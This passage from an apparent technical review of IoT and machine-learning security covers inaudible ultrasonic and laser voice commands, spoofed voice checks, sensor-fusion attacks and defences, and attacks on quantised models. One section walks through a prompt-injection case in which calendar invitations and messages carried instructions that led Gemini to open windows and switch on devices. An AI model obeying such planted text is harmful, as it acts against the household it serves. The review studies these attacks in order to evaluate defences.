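Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Nearly all of them accepted ultrasonic commands. The commands worked from up to 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s and 165 cm on an Amazon Echo speaker, but only 10 cm on the navigation system of an Audi car. Background noise also limited the attack. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise, and 30% of the time with street noise.

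Most of these tests used laboratory equipment. A portable transmitter, made from a phone and less than $3 worth of extra parts, had a range of 27 cm. An attacker might get that close to a phone on a café table, but would be unlikely to get that close to a speaker in someone else's kitchen.

The most direct defence is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus comes close, since it reacted to the ultrasonic wake word only from 2 cm away and recognised none of the commands. For existing microphones, Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not build, an extra circuit before the filter that would detect a modulated ultrasonic tone and subtract the command it carries.

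The researchers tested a software detector. The recovered command contains distortion, represented by the ½m² term in the formula, that makes it differ from ordinary speech, and they found visible differences between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They trained a support vector machine on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", half of them ultrasonic, and it classified all 14 remaining recordings correctly. This is very little evidence that the detector is reliable. Only seven of the 14 recordings were genuine, and a detector that wrongly rejected a fifth of genuine commands would still accept all seven about one time in five. All the voices also came from two speech synthesis programs, and no attacker tried to remove the distortion.

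A later detector, EarArray, instead compares the strength of a sound across several microphones. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, so its strength should differ more between microphones at different distances from the source. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray detected 99.0% of inaudible commands and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. An attacker can shape the signal to hide a distortion but can't change how quickly ultrasound fades. A household would still need to know how often EarArray blocks genuine commands, since the household will give thousands of them for every attack.

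### Commands in light

Turning up the volume of an ultrasonic attack extends its range only slightly, because the attacker's loudspeaker also distorts sound and makes the command audible. Sugawara and colleagues report that earlier researchers avoided this by splitting the signal among 61 speakers, but reached only 7.6 metres in open space. Windows shorten the range further.

Sugawara and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the opening of a microphone, which produced the same kind of signal as speech. To find out why, they opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. The strongest response came from the small chip that measures the membrane's movement, because light creates electric currents in semiconductors. Light on the membrane also produced a signal, probably because it made the membrane vibrate.

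They tested 17 devices with four commands and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every command three times in a row. The table gives some of the results. The 5 mW laser is as strong as a legal laser pointer in the United States, and the 60 mW laser can injure eyes.

| Device | Lowest power needed at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home speaker | 0.5 mW | at least 110 m | at least 50 m |
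| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 70 m | at least 50 m |
| Echo Plus speaker, 2nd generation | 2.9 mW | 50 m | at least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini speaker | 16 mW | not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | not tested | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | not tested | 5 m |

The "at least" figures, 110 metres for the weak laser and 50 metres for the strong one, are the lengths of the corridors. In a more realistic trial, the researchers aimed a 5 mW laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a window sill 75 metres away, and the command worked through a closed double-glazed window. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim, so moving the speaker away from the window is a free and fairly effective defence.

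An opaque coating over the microphone's chip stopped light from producing a signal in the chip but not in the membrane. A plate or shutter that blocks straight beams while letting sound pass around it would protect both. Sugawara and colleagues found such designs in earlier work on protecting microphones from sudden pressure but did not test them against light. The cloth over the Home Mini's microphones did not stop the attack, though it may be one reason attacking that speaker took 32 times as much power as attacking the Google Home.

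Software could detect laser commands by comparing the signals from a device's microphones. If the microphones are 7 cm apart, the voice of a person two metres away reaches all of them at almost the same volume, while a narrow laser beam produces a signal in only one. The tested devices evidently made no such comparison, since they accepted commands from a single microphone.

An attacker who knows about the check could use several lasers or a wider beam. Sugawara and colleagues showed that a wide beam works by lighting up an entire Google Home from 10 metres away with a modified laser flashlight. The flashlight ran at 1 watt, 200 times the power of the weak laser, and its range is limited because the beam spreads. They left both the check and an attack on it to future work, so the flashlight shows only that the check would make the attack harder, not impossible. Checking when the signal arrives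 might not help much, because a wide beam reaches all the microphones at once, just as a voice directly above them does.

### Questions, PINs and familiar voices

A device can also ask a simple random question before it carries out a command such as unlocking a door. An attacker behind a closed window can't hear the question, so they won't know the answer. Sugawara and colleagues expect the extra step to put some users off, and they did not measure how well it works.

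A spoken PIN is weaker than a random question because it stays the same, and anyone who overhears it can use it again. Some products also implemented it badly. At the time of the study, one popular smart lock allowed unlimited wrong attempts through Google Assistant. Each attempt took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes took 36 hours. Alexa allowed three attempts before requiring the phone app, so a guesser had a 3 in 10,000 chance of success.

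Recognising the owner's voice protected the tested devices much less than users might expect. Smart speakers used it mainly to personalise their answers. Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked unfamiliar voices from making purchases but not from unlocking doors. Phones and tablets checked for the owner's voice, but Apple's and Google's assistants did so only for the wake word, so a man's voice could give the command after a woman's voice had said "Hey Siri".

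The voice check was also easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried the wake word in 89 others, and Siri accepted 35 of them. Sugawara and colleagues trained four phones and tablets on a real woman's voice. For each device, they found a voice it accepted among the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service. An attacker who can try a few dozen voices therefore doesn't need gradients to fool the check. These voices weren't adversarial examples, because nobody had computed them to fool the model.

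### Sounds that people hear and recognisers misread

These voice checks failed because a learned model confused two sounds that a person could have told apart. Attackers can also try to cause such errors in the speech recogniser. If they succeed, people hear noise or a harmless recording while the recogniser outputs a command. As with other types of data, the attacker can use the model's gradient to adjust the input, here moving the recogniser's output towards the chosen text.

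The room then alters the sound before it reaches the microphone, much as transmission through the air alters a radio perturbation. If the sound also bounces off a wall, along a path about 1.7 metres longer than the direct one, the echo arrives 5 milliseconds late. A 1,000 Hz tone completes five full cycles in that time, so the echo strengthens it, while a 900 Hz tone completes four and a half, so the echo weakens it. Moving the loudspeaker changes which frequencies are strengthened and weakened. A change that works when the attacker feeds the file straight into the recogniser may therefore fail in a living room. The attacker can optimise the change over many simulated rooms at once, but a change that has to work in all of them will usually be larger and easier to hear.

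Researchers had disguised audible commands in this way before either of the hidden-signal studies. Zhang and colleagues turned to ultrasound partly because, they say, people sometimes notice the garbled sounds. Neither they nor Sugawara and colleagues measured how often a disguised command succeeds in a room, so the distances they report are not evidence about this kind of attack.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to play any sound. Speech recognisers regularly confuse some words that sound alike. In "skill squatting", which Sugawara and colleagues also describe, an attacker publishes a voice app whose name the recogniser tends to confuse with that of a legitimate app. A user who says the legitimate name correctly then gets the attacker's app. Shielding the microphones or comparing their signals would not help, because the sound is genuine.

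### Instructions in a calendar invitation

Newer assistants built on large language models also process text written by other people. Google's Gemini, for example, can summarise a user's email and calendar and operate devices in the home. A central language model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls specialised agents, such as those for the calendar and the home. The agents' results are added to the orchestrator's input, and language models cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. Activity recognisers built on language models have the same problem, but they only output a label, whereas Gemini can control physical devices such as windows.

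Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, exploited this with calendar invitations, using only their own accounts. The attacker put instructions in an invitation's title, worded to seem as if they came after the calendar data. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the title to the orchestrator.

Gemini's design did not allow the calendar agent to start the home agent. The injected text got around this by telling the orchestrator to wait until the user typed a common reply such as "thanks". The orchestrator then called the home agent itself, which it was allowed to do. The researchers used this method to open windows, switch on a boiler and turn on lights. Similar calendar invitations started a Zoom video call on the user's phone and sent the titles of the user's meetings to an outside server.

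The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that adds invitations automatically. Restricting automatic additions to known senders stops strangers but not a former partner or a colleague. Authenticating messages doesn't help either, because the invitation really does come from its stated sender.

Nassi and colleagues report 14 attack scenarios but did not carry out all of them. For disinformation they cite someone else's demonstration, and they describe a self-spreading worm only as a possible extension. They give no success rates, so the study shows that these attacks were possible but not how reliably they worked. They rate 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, but their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. The 73% figure fits only if the video call, which they started both by invitation and by email, is counted twice, giving 11 out of 15.

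### Google's defences and a later attack

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a response printed in the paper, Google describes the scenarios as theoretical, although the researchers had operated real devices. Google also lists the defences it had deployed by June. Gemini asked users to confirm sensitive operations, including control of devices, and handled suspicious links more strictly. Classifiers also checked incoming content for malicious instructions. Google tested these measures internally by rerunning the original attacks and many variations of them.

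Nassi and colleagues estimated, from their own scoring rather than a test, that a similar set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or below. They assumed that getting past the defences would take an AI expert with a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. On their scale from 0 to 3, the likelihood of an attack averaged 1.17 across six factors, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would have put the opening of windows back at high risk.

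Yair's company, SafeBreach (2026), followed with an adaptive attack that got past Google's earlier defences using messages sent through WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. On Android phones, Gemini can read notifications from these apps aloud and reply to them, so the text of a message reaches the language model. The attackers hid their instructions in a foreign language or in links that Gemini did not read out, and could again control home devices. According to SecurityWeek, SafeBreach told Google about the attack in August 2025, about two months after Google's response to the first study.

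Google fixed the problem in mid-November 2025 by improving its classifiers, SecurityWeek reports. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. But the improved classifiers are also learned models, and the previous version had passed Google's tests with variations of known attacks before a new kind of attack got past it.

Other defences don't depend on recognising malicious text. Nassi and colleagues suggest blocking certain actions once the assistant has read outside content, or running each request twice, with and without that content. If the assistant would open the window only when the invitation is included, the invitation must have caused the action, and the assistant should ask the user first. Running requests twice roughly doubles the computation, and the researchers did not test it. A confirmation question helps against the laser attack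 because the attacker is outside and can't answer. Here the legitimate user answers, so the question protects the home only if it accurately describes what the assistant is about to do. Ordinary software should therefore read the pending command and ask "Open the bedroom window?", because a language model that has already followed the attacker's instructions may ask about something else.

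## Whether a second type of sensor protects the first

A laser aimed at a smart speaker can imitate a voice, but it can't make a person appear in front of a camera. If the home also had a camera, the voice assistant could reject spoken commands while the room is empty. This is the usual security argument for sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision. An attacker would have to spoof every sensor at once, because spoofing only some of them would produce conflicting readings that reveal the attack.

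Most of the evidence comes from vehicles, which carry cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicles' perception. Sixteen recommended fusion, or combining data from different sensors, as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they had demonstrated. Only six attacked the fusion stage.

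### What disagreement reveals

Suppose the storeroom has both a thermometer and a camera that looks for flames. If only one of them reports a fire, the gateway can't tell which is wrong. Adding the camera makes one attack harder and another easier, depending on how the gateway handles such disagreements. If it sounds the alarm when either sensor reports a fire, an attacker must deceive both to hide a fire but only one to cause a false alarm. If it waits for both to agree, an attacker can hide a fire by deceiving one but must deceive both to cause a false alarm.

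With three sensors, the gateway can accept the readings of the two that agree. This fails if the attacker controls two of them, just as the residual test failed when two of three power meters gave false readings.

Sensor readings also differ when nobody is attacking. A camera captures a flame at once, while a thermometer across the room may take minutes to register the heat. A gateway that treated every such difference as an attack would raise false attack alarms during real fires.

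### Where a model combines its inputs

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish three ways to combine sensor data. Early fusion joins raw data or simple features before any joint processing, for example by adding radar distances to a camera image as an extra colour channel. In middle fusion, a separate network extracts features from each sensor's data, and later layers merge them. Late fusion keeps each sensor's data separate until near the output, then combines high-level features or finished predictions. According to Khan and colleagues, early fusion needs precise calibration between the sensors and a lot of computation, while late fusion makes it easier to replace one part.

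Ordinary training doesn't prepare any of these models for a compromised sensor, because it favors whatever combination of sensors gives the most accurate answers on untampered recordings. If the camera was nearly always right in training, the model may give it nine tenths of the weight, and the thermometer's score can then never outweigh the camera's. Equal weights don't solve this, because one extreme score can control a plain average, as a Byzantine client's update can in federated learning.

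Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, altering one sensor's data at a time. They changed the images in eight ways and the radar data in three. The image changes included distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera and several kinds of blur, some of which imitated an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. Moderate changes to the images severely reduced accuracy in object detection and distance estimation, while changes to the radar data did much less harm. The researchers attribute this to the models' heavy reliance on detailed camera features and their filtering of the sparse radar points.

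The result gives little support for radar as a safeguard. If a model barely uses a sensor, attacking that sensor has little effect, but the sensor also can't correct errors caused by an attack on the camera. It is also hard to judge when blurring an image and altering radar points are equally strong attacks. All five models used middle or late fusion because the early-fusion models were not open source, so the study doesn't show which of the three fusion designs is safest.

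An attacker may be able to fool a model that uses two sensors by attacking only the less important one. In camera-lidar models, the lidar supplies most of the information about distance and shape. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes an attack through the camera alone, in which a patch attached to a vehicle kept such a model from detecting the vehicle.

Attacks through the lidar alone have also worked. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports one that defeated all eight algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. This "frustum attack" places false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. A single image doesn't measure distance directly, so comparing it with the lidar data doesn't reveal the false points.

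### Finding the odd one out

A more robust model needs a way to identify which input to ignore. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this in models with three inputs. A separate network extracts features from each input. Another network, called the "odd-one-out" network, then compares the three sets of features and outputs four probabilities. Three give the probability that a particular input doesn't fit the others, and the fourth gives the probability that all the inputs are consistent.

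For k inputs, the odd-one-out network learns by minimising the average of

L = −log o(z)ₖ₊₁ − Σᵢ log o(zᵢ*, z₋ᵢ)ᵢ

where zᵢ* stands for the features of input i after an attack and z₋ᵢ for the unaltered features of the other inputs. The loss is low when the network recognises unaltered data as consistent and, for every attacked example, picks out the input that the attacker changed.

The fusion step then uses these probabilities as weights:

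z_out = Σᵢ₌₁…ₖ₊₁ o(z)ᵢ · eᵢ(z)

Here e₁ is a small network that combines all the inputs except the first, e₂ leaves out the second, and so on, while eₖ₊₁ uses them all. Suppose an attacker alters the camera image, and the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 0.90 to the camera, 0.04 and 0.03 to the other two inputs, and 0.03 to "all consistent". Then 90% of the result comes from the combination that ignores the camera, but the attacker can still influence the other 10%.

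Yang and colleagues used adversarial training only on the part of the model that combines the inputs. They trained the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers, and left the three feature networks unchanged. In every training step they attacked each input in turn, replacing a word in text inputs and using PGD against the complete model for all others.

They tested the method on three tasks. For EPIC-Kitchens, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, the model must name an action such as "open door" from the picture, motion and sound. For KITTI, a set of road scenes, it must find cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera image, a lidar depth map and a second depth map computed from a pair of camera views. For CMU-MOSI, it must decide whether a filmed movie review is positive or negative from the picture, sound and words.

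The table gives accuracy for the first and last tasks and, for KITTI, the average precision for cars, which reflects both how many cars the model finds and how many of its detections are correct. Ordinary fusion here means joining the features and training on unaltered data. The last column comes from models that never received the attacked input, so it shows roughly what a perfect odd-one-out network would achieve.

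| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | none | 30.2% | 31.4% | – |
| Kitchen actions | picture | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Kitchen actions | motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Kitchen actions | sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars | none | 93.5% | 90.6% | – |
| Cars | camera image | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
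| Cars | lidar depth | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Cars | stereo depth | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Film reviews | none | 79.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Film reviews | sound | 56.9% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Film reviews | picture | 51.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Film reviews | words | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Ordinary fusion's accuracy collapsed on the first two tasks even though two of the three inputs were intact. On film reviews, its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, or below it. Averaging the outputs of three separate models did about as badly. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its inputs. When Yang and colleagues computed the changes on a model with only one input and applied them to the ordinary fusion model, it still identified fewer than 0.5% of kitchen actions correctly.

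Odd-one-out fusion recovered most of the loss. It also beat the best earlier robust method by 8 to 14 points on kitchen actions, 28 to 48 on cars and 4 to 7 on film reviews. On clean data, it lowered performance on cars by almost three points, although Yang and colleagues say that it doesn't degrade clean performance. Their claim is true for the other two tasks.

The odd-one-out network identified the attacked input in 94% to 98% of cases on KITTI but only 73% to 89% on EPIC-Kitchens. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy, since the three KITTI inputs show much the same scene, while the sound of a kitchen may reveal little about the picture. On unaltered kitchen clips the network was right only 67% of the time, wrongly flagging an input in a third of them. These errors didn't reduce the model's accuracy, but they mean an operator couldn't use the network as an alarm.

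On film reviews, the odd-one-out network seems to have contributed less than it appears to in the table. When a random network replaced it, accuracy under an attack on the sound was 74.5%, slightly higher than with the trained network. Under an attack on the words, accuracy was 63.0% with the random network and 66.1% with the trained one. Much of the gain must therefore come from training the fusion layers on attacked data. But on kitchen actions, the version with the random network scored zero under every attack.

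### How strong the test was

The PGD attack had full access to the defended model, including the odd-one-out network, whereas many of the defences in earlier sections were tested against attacks with less access. But it took only ten steps, and the design may hide the gradient. Once the odd-one-out network identifies the camera as the odd input with near certainty, the output hardly depends on the camera, so the gradient is of little use to the attacker. A better attack might first make the network misidentify an unaltered input as the odd one, and only then push the output towards a wrong answer.

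Yang and colleagues don't report an attack designed to defeat the defence, and nobody else seems to have published one. Yang's team did attack the extracted features directly, and accuracy on kitchen actions stayed between 20.8% and 23.5%, which is some evidence that the defence doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

A more serious limitation is that the three inputs don't come from three separate sensors. Software computes the motion input in EPIC-Kitchens from the video, and the stereo depth map in KITTI from camera images. The tests altered each input separately, as a digital file, but a person who sticks a pattern on a real car may change the camera image and the stereo depth map together. The two false inputs might then agree with each other, and only the lidar would differ. Converting a traffic record into an image and adding it as another input would have the same flaw, because both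 inputs would come from the same measurement.

The method also needs at least three inputs. A device with one camera and one motion sensor can detect that they disagree, but it can't use a majority vote to decide which one to trust.

### One object that hides from camera and lidar

Sensors that work on different physical principles may react to the same object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for an attack that would affect both cameras and lidar. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar point cloud. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects lidar, and researchers had used lasers to mislead lidar but not the camera networks in vehicles.

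Cao and colleagues started with a digital model of a traffic cone and moved the points on its surface by up to 2 cm in each direction, searching for a shape that a camera network and a lidar network would both miss. Gradient methods calculate how a small change in shape affects the output, but lidar software sorts points into cells, and a point is either inside a cell or outside it, so this step has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, much as other researchers did to break defences that hide the gradient.

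The researchers assumed an attacker who knows both networks, and tested software from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, which both use late fusion with fixed rules. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their detections could have recovered it. They inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car. The altered cone and a bench went undetected every time, and a toy car large enough for a child went undetected in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the damage alone doesn't explain the result. A toy car whose shape was computed for a different pair of networks still escaped detection about 75% of the time.

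The physical tests were smaller. With a real lidar on a car, the network missed a 3D-printed cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. Cao and colleagues then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors together on a paper road, using an altered cone about one seventh of its real size. Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions but detected an ordinary cone at 19. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. The miniature test makes it plausible that a full-size object could deceive both sensors on a real road, but no test has shown this.

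Adding radar doesn't necessarily restore the protection. Khan and colleagues report that later researchers designed objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

A second sensor may add less protection than the usual calculation suggests if the same object can fool both sensors. That calculation assumes that attacks on the two sensors succeed independently, so if each succeeds one time in ten, both succeed together only one time in a hundred. If the same object causes both errors, both attacks may succeed together almost one time in ten.

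### Shared clocks, networks and owners

Sensors can also fail together because of how a system connects them. A fusion model combines its readings as if they describe the same moment. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, delaying the lidar data by one frame lowered a detection score by 88.5%, and delaying the camera by three frames lowered a tracking score by 73%. Every reading was genuine, so a signature alone would not have exposed the attack. The system would also need trustworthy timestamps.

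Adding devices offers little protection if one attacker can take over many of them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 devices that report to a fusion centre, which uses a support vector machine to make a yes-or-no decision. The attacker controls some of the devices and sees the centre's decisions, but doesn't know its decision rule or the other devices' readings. It uses what it can see to train a neural network to predict the decisions. It then falsifies readings only in rounds selected according to the network's confidence, and otherwise sends true readings to avoid attention.

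Suppose 20 devices decide by majority vote, the right answer is "yes", and an attacker makes the 8 devices it controls vote "no". If all 12 honest devices vote "yes", the attacker loses 12 to 8. If three of them are mistaken, the attacker wins 11 to 9. The attacker therefore does best to wait for rounds when the honest devices are likely to be unsure.

When the attacker controlled 8 of the 20 devices, up to 83% of the attempted attacks changed the centre's decision. This figure covers only the rounds in which the attacker acted. It is unclear how many decisions were wrong overall, because Luo and colleagues say in one place that a higher confidence threshold means fewer attacks and in another that it means more. The readings were artificial, drawn from two bell curves. The attacker also controlled 40% of the devices, which is more than the "small part" the researchers describe. They suggest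 keeping the centre's decisions secret and looking for groups of devices that act together, but they tested neither.

An attacker can also choose a moment when the system isn't using its strongest sensor. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a car as a set of states, such as lane keeping and parking, that rely on different inputs. Their calculations show that the best attack in one state may be to push the car into another, where it depends on a sensor that is easier to fool. The work is at an early stage and uses a simplified car.

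### Images and motion readings on a drone

Small devices often combine sensors with a fixed formula instead of a learned one. Chowdhury, Islam and Noor (2020), in *Anomaly Detection in Unsupervised Surveillance Setting Using Ensemble of Multimodal Data*, did this to detect malfunctions in a surveillance drone. One network estimates how far the camera's view has tilted from normal, and two autoencoders check the drone's motion and magnetic-field readings. The system adds up the three scores:

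N = 1.0 · σ_d + 0.9 · σ_m + 0.75 · σ_I

Here σ_d is the score for motion, σ_m is the score for the magnetic field, and σ_I is the tilt divided by 90 degrees. The system reports a malfunction when N reaches 1. On unaltered data, the system was right 97.8% of the time.

With this formula, the motion readings can prevent an attacker who controls only the images from hiding a fault, but they can't prevent false alarms. Suppose a faulty drone has a σ_d of 0.8, a σ_m of 0.5 and a tilt of 45 degrees, so N is about 1.63. An attacker who makes the view look level lowers N to 1.25, and the system still reports the fault. On a healthy drone where σ_d and σ_m are both 0.2, images that appear tilted by 75 degrees raise N to just over 1 and cause a false alarm.

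Chowdhury and colleagues attacked the images with a perturbation budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, eight times what Yang and colleagues allowed for pictures of kitchens. Accuracy fell to 64% under FGSM and 4% under PGD. Adversarial training raised it to 89.9% under FGSM and 92.3% under PGD. It also raised accuracy from 4% to 84.6% against patches placed in the scene.

The retrained model did better against PGD than against FGSM, which is odd because PGD is normally the stronger attack. The researchers may have reused the old adversarial images instead of computing new ones against the retrained model. They also don't say whether the figures are for the image network alone or for the combined score, and they report no attack on the motion readings. The study therefore provides evidence about adversarial training for images, but not about how much the motion sensor helped.

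### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor helps most when no single physical cause can mislead both. In the storeroom, a gas sensor protects the thermometer better than a second thermometer beside it would, because cold air affects both thermometers but doesn't remove smoke or gas. Several microphones share the same weaknesses, although comparing their signals can reveal a laser beam narrow enough to hit only one of them.

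A second sensor also protects the first only if an attacker cannot take over both in one step. The storeroom's thermometer and gas sensor sit on the same device and share a radio and a key, so an attacker who captures the device can falsify both readings. If the gas sensor were on a separate device with its own key, the attacker would have to capture both devices. In a fitness band, the accelerometer and the gyroscope measure different things, but anyone who controls the band's software controls both.

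Finally, the fusion rule must be able to discount an input that has become unreliable. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against one another, and falling back on the remaining sensors when one fails. They derived these proposals from their results but did not build or test them.

Engineers can test a fusion rule by attacking one input and comparing the result with that of a model that never had that input. Ordinary fusion failed this test in every one of Yang and colleagues' attacks shown above. Odd-one-out fusion came much closer to passing, but still did slightly worse than the model without the attacked input. An extra sensor therefore has to improve accuracy in normal use enough to justify giving attackers another input to attack.

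## Small processors and the cost of defence

The odd-one-out method runs several neural networks for every decision, but many IoT devices can barely run one. These devices often use a microcontroller, a single chip with a slow processor and a small memory. Developers have to shrink a model to fit it on the chip. This changes the model that an attacker faces, and the chip still has little room for a defence.

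### Fitting a model into a microcontroller

Developers usually train a model with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take up four bytes each. Quantisation replaces them with small integers. In the common 8-bit form, a value x becomes

q = round(x / S) + Z

The scale S is the distance between neighbouring levels, and the zero-point Z is the integer that represents zero. The stored integer q must lie between −128 and 127. To recover an approximation of the original value, the device computes S · (q − Z).

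Suppose the values in a layer run from −1.0 to 4.1. Dividing this range into 255 steps gives S = 0.02, and Z must be −78 for −1.0 to become −128. For a value of 0.537, x / S is 26.85, which rounds to 27, and adding Z gives q = −51. Converting −51 back gives 0.54. Every value between 0.53 and 0.55 maps to the same level.

Quantising the parameters reduces their memory use to a quarter. The radio classifier trained by robust distillation, for example, would shrink from about 900 KiB to 225 KiB. Developers often also quantise the activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next.

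Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least, usually those closest to zero. Setting them to zero does not save memory by itself, because the device must still record which ones are left. If each remaining one-byte parameter needs a second byte for its position, pruning half of the parameters saves nothing, and pruning 80% reduces the model to 40% of its size. Developers can avoid this overhead by removing whole filters.

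According to *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), developers train and quantise a model first, then optimise it for a particular chip. In *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud*, Cherappa, Cho and colleagues (2026) report that pruning can make a model either more or less robust. They recommend testing the model at the precision and compression it will have on the device.

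### Attacks on quantised models

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) compared full-precision, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of three small image models. One sorts pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, one detects people, and one recognises coffee plant diseases. Quantisation to 8 bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Six of Costa and Pinto's ten attacks need exact gradients, which the quantised models do not provide, so the researchers computed these attacks on the full-precision model and transferred the results. The other four use only a model's outputs, so they also ran those directly on the quantised models. The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models under some of these attacks. Without an attack, the full-precision model scored 88.3% and the 8-bit model 87.5%.

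| Attack | Full-precision model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square (L∞) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞) | 0.0% | – | 5.6% |

Transferred attacks lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy to as little as 5.6%. Testing the model only with direct ZOO and Square attacks would therefore make quantisation look like a much better defence than it is. The 87.5% accuracy under ZOO is the same as the accuracy without an attack, because ZOO did not change any pixels.

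The size of the changes explains much of the difference between the transferred attacks. The original pictures have 256 levels per colour, so neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, changed each value by only 0.001 on average. Rounding to 8 bits erases most changes that small. Carlini-Wagner's L∞ version changed each value by 0.0044 on average, slightly more than one level, and these changes mostly survived. A camera that outputs 8-bit pictures would erase DeepFool's changes too, giving a full-precision model some of the same protection.

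The Boundary and GeoDA attacks need only the model's predicted labels. Both fooled the 8-bit model directly, but Boundary changed inputs about seven times as much on average as it did for the full-precision model (an L2 distance of 1.38 against 0.19). Costa and Pinto conclude that quantisation moves inputs further from the decision boundary. Rounding may also have made the search less efficient, in which case a better attack would find smaller changes. The researchers chose the attack settings using the full-precision models and kept them for the quantised ones, which favours the latter.

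### Why rounding hides the gradient

ZOO estimates a gradient by raising and lowering each input by a small amount h and comparing the outputs:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

Suppose f only rounds its input, with the scale of 0.02 used above. Without the rounding, its slope would be 1. With h = 0.0001 and x = 0.537, both outputs are 0.54 and the estimated slope is 0. At x = 0.55, one output is 0.54 and the other 0.56, so the estimate is 100. The attacker therefore gets either no direction or a slope that is far too large. An attacker who computes the slope on an unrounded copy gets 1 and knows which way to change the input.

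This effect, called gradient masking, misled the tester of the storeroom alarm. Costa and Pinto found that 88% of the estimated gradient values were zero for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, compared with 70% for the full-precision version. That 70% is surprisingly high for a model without rounding, so the estimation method itself probably produced many of the zeros.

They also argue that quantisation changes the gradient's direction. On two of the three tasks, they found that the gradients of the full-precision and quantised models were at right angles. This is hard to reconcile with AutoAttack's success, since most of its component attacks follow the full-precision gradient and still fooled the 8-bit model almost every time.

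### Copying the model from a circuit board

An attacker who buys a device rarely gets the full-precision original model. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether an approximate copy is enough. They assumed the attacker could disconnect the camera, feed pictures straight into the microcontroller and observe the predicted label, for example from a pin that switches on when the device detects a person.

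The attacker feeds 50,000 pictures to the target model and trains a larger, full-precision network on the labels it returns. This copy agreed with the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model on 83% to 84% of pictures. The researchers then ran PGD on the copy with a perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, and fed the altered pictures to the 8-bit model. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%.

The attack lowered the full-precision model's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, almost as much as it lowered the quantised model's. This contradicts Huckelberry and colleagues' conclusion that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, and suggests that quantisation made hardly any difference once the attacker had a copy. They also report that their attack beat earlier ones that rely on class probabilities by more than 20 points, but they took the figures for the earlier attacks from Costa and Pinto,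 whose L∞ version of Square could change each pixel by only 0.01.

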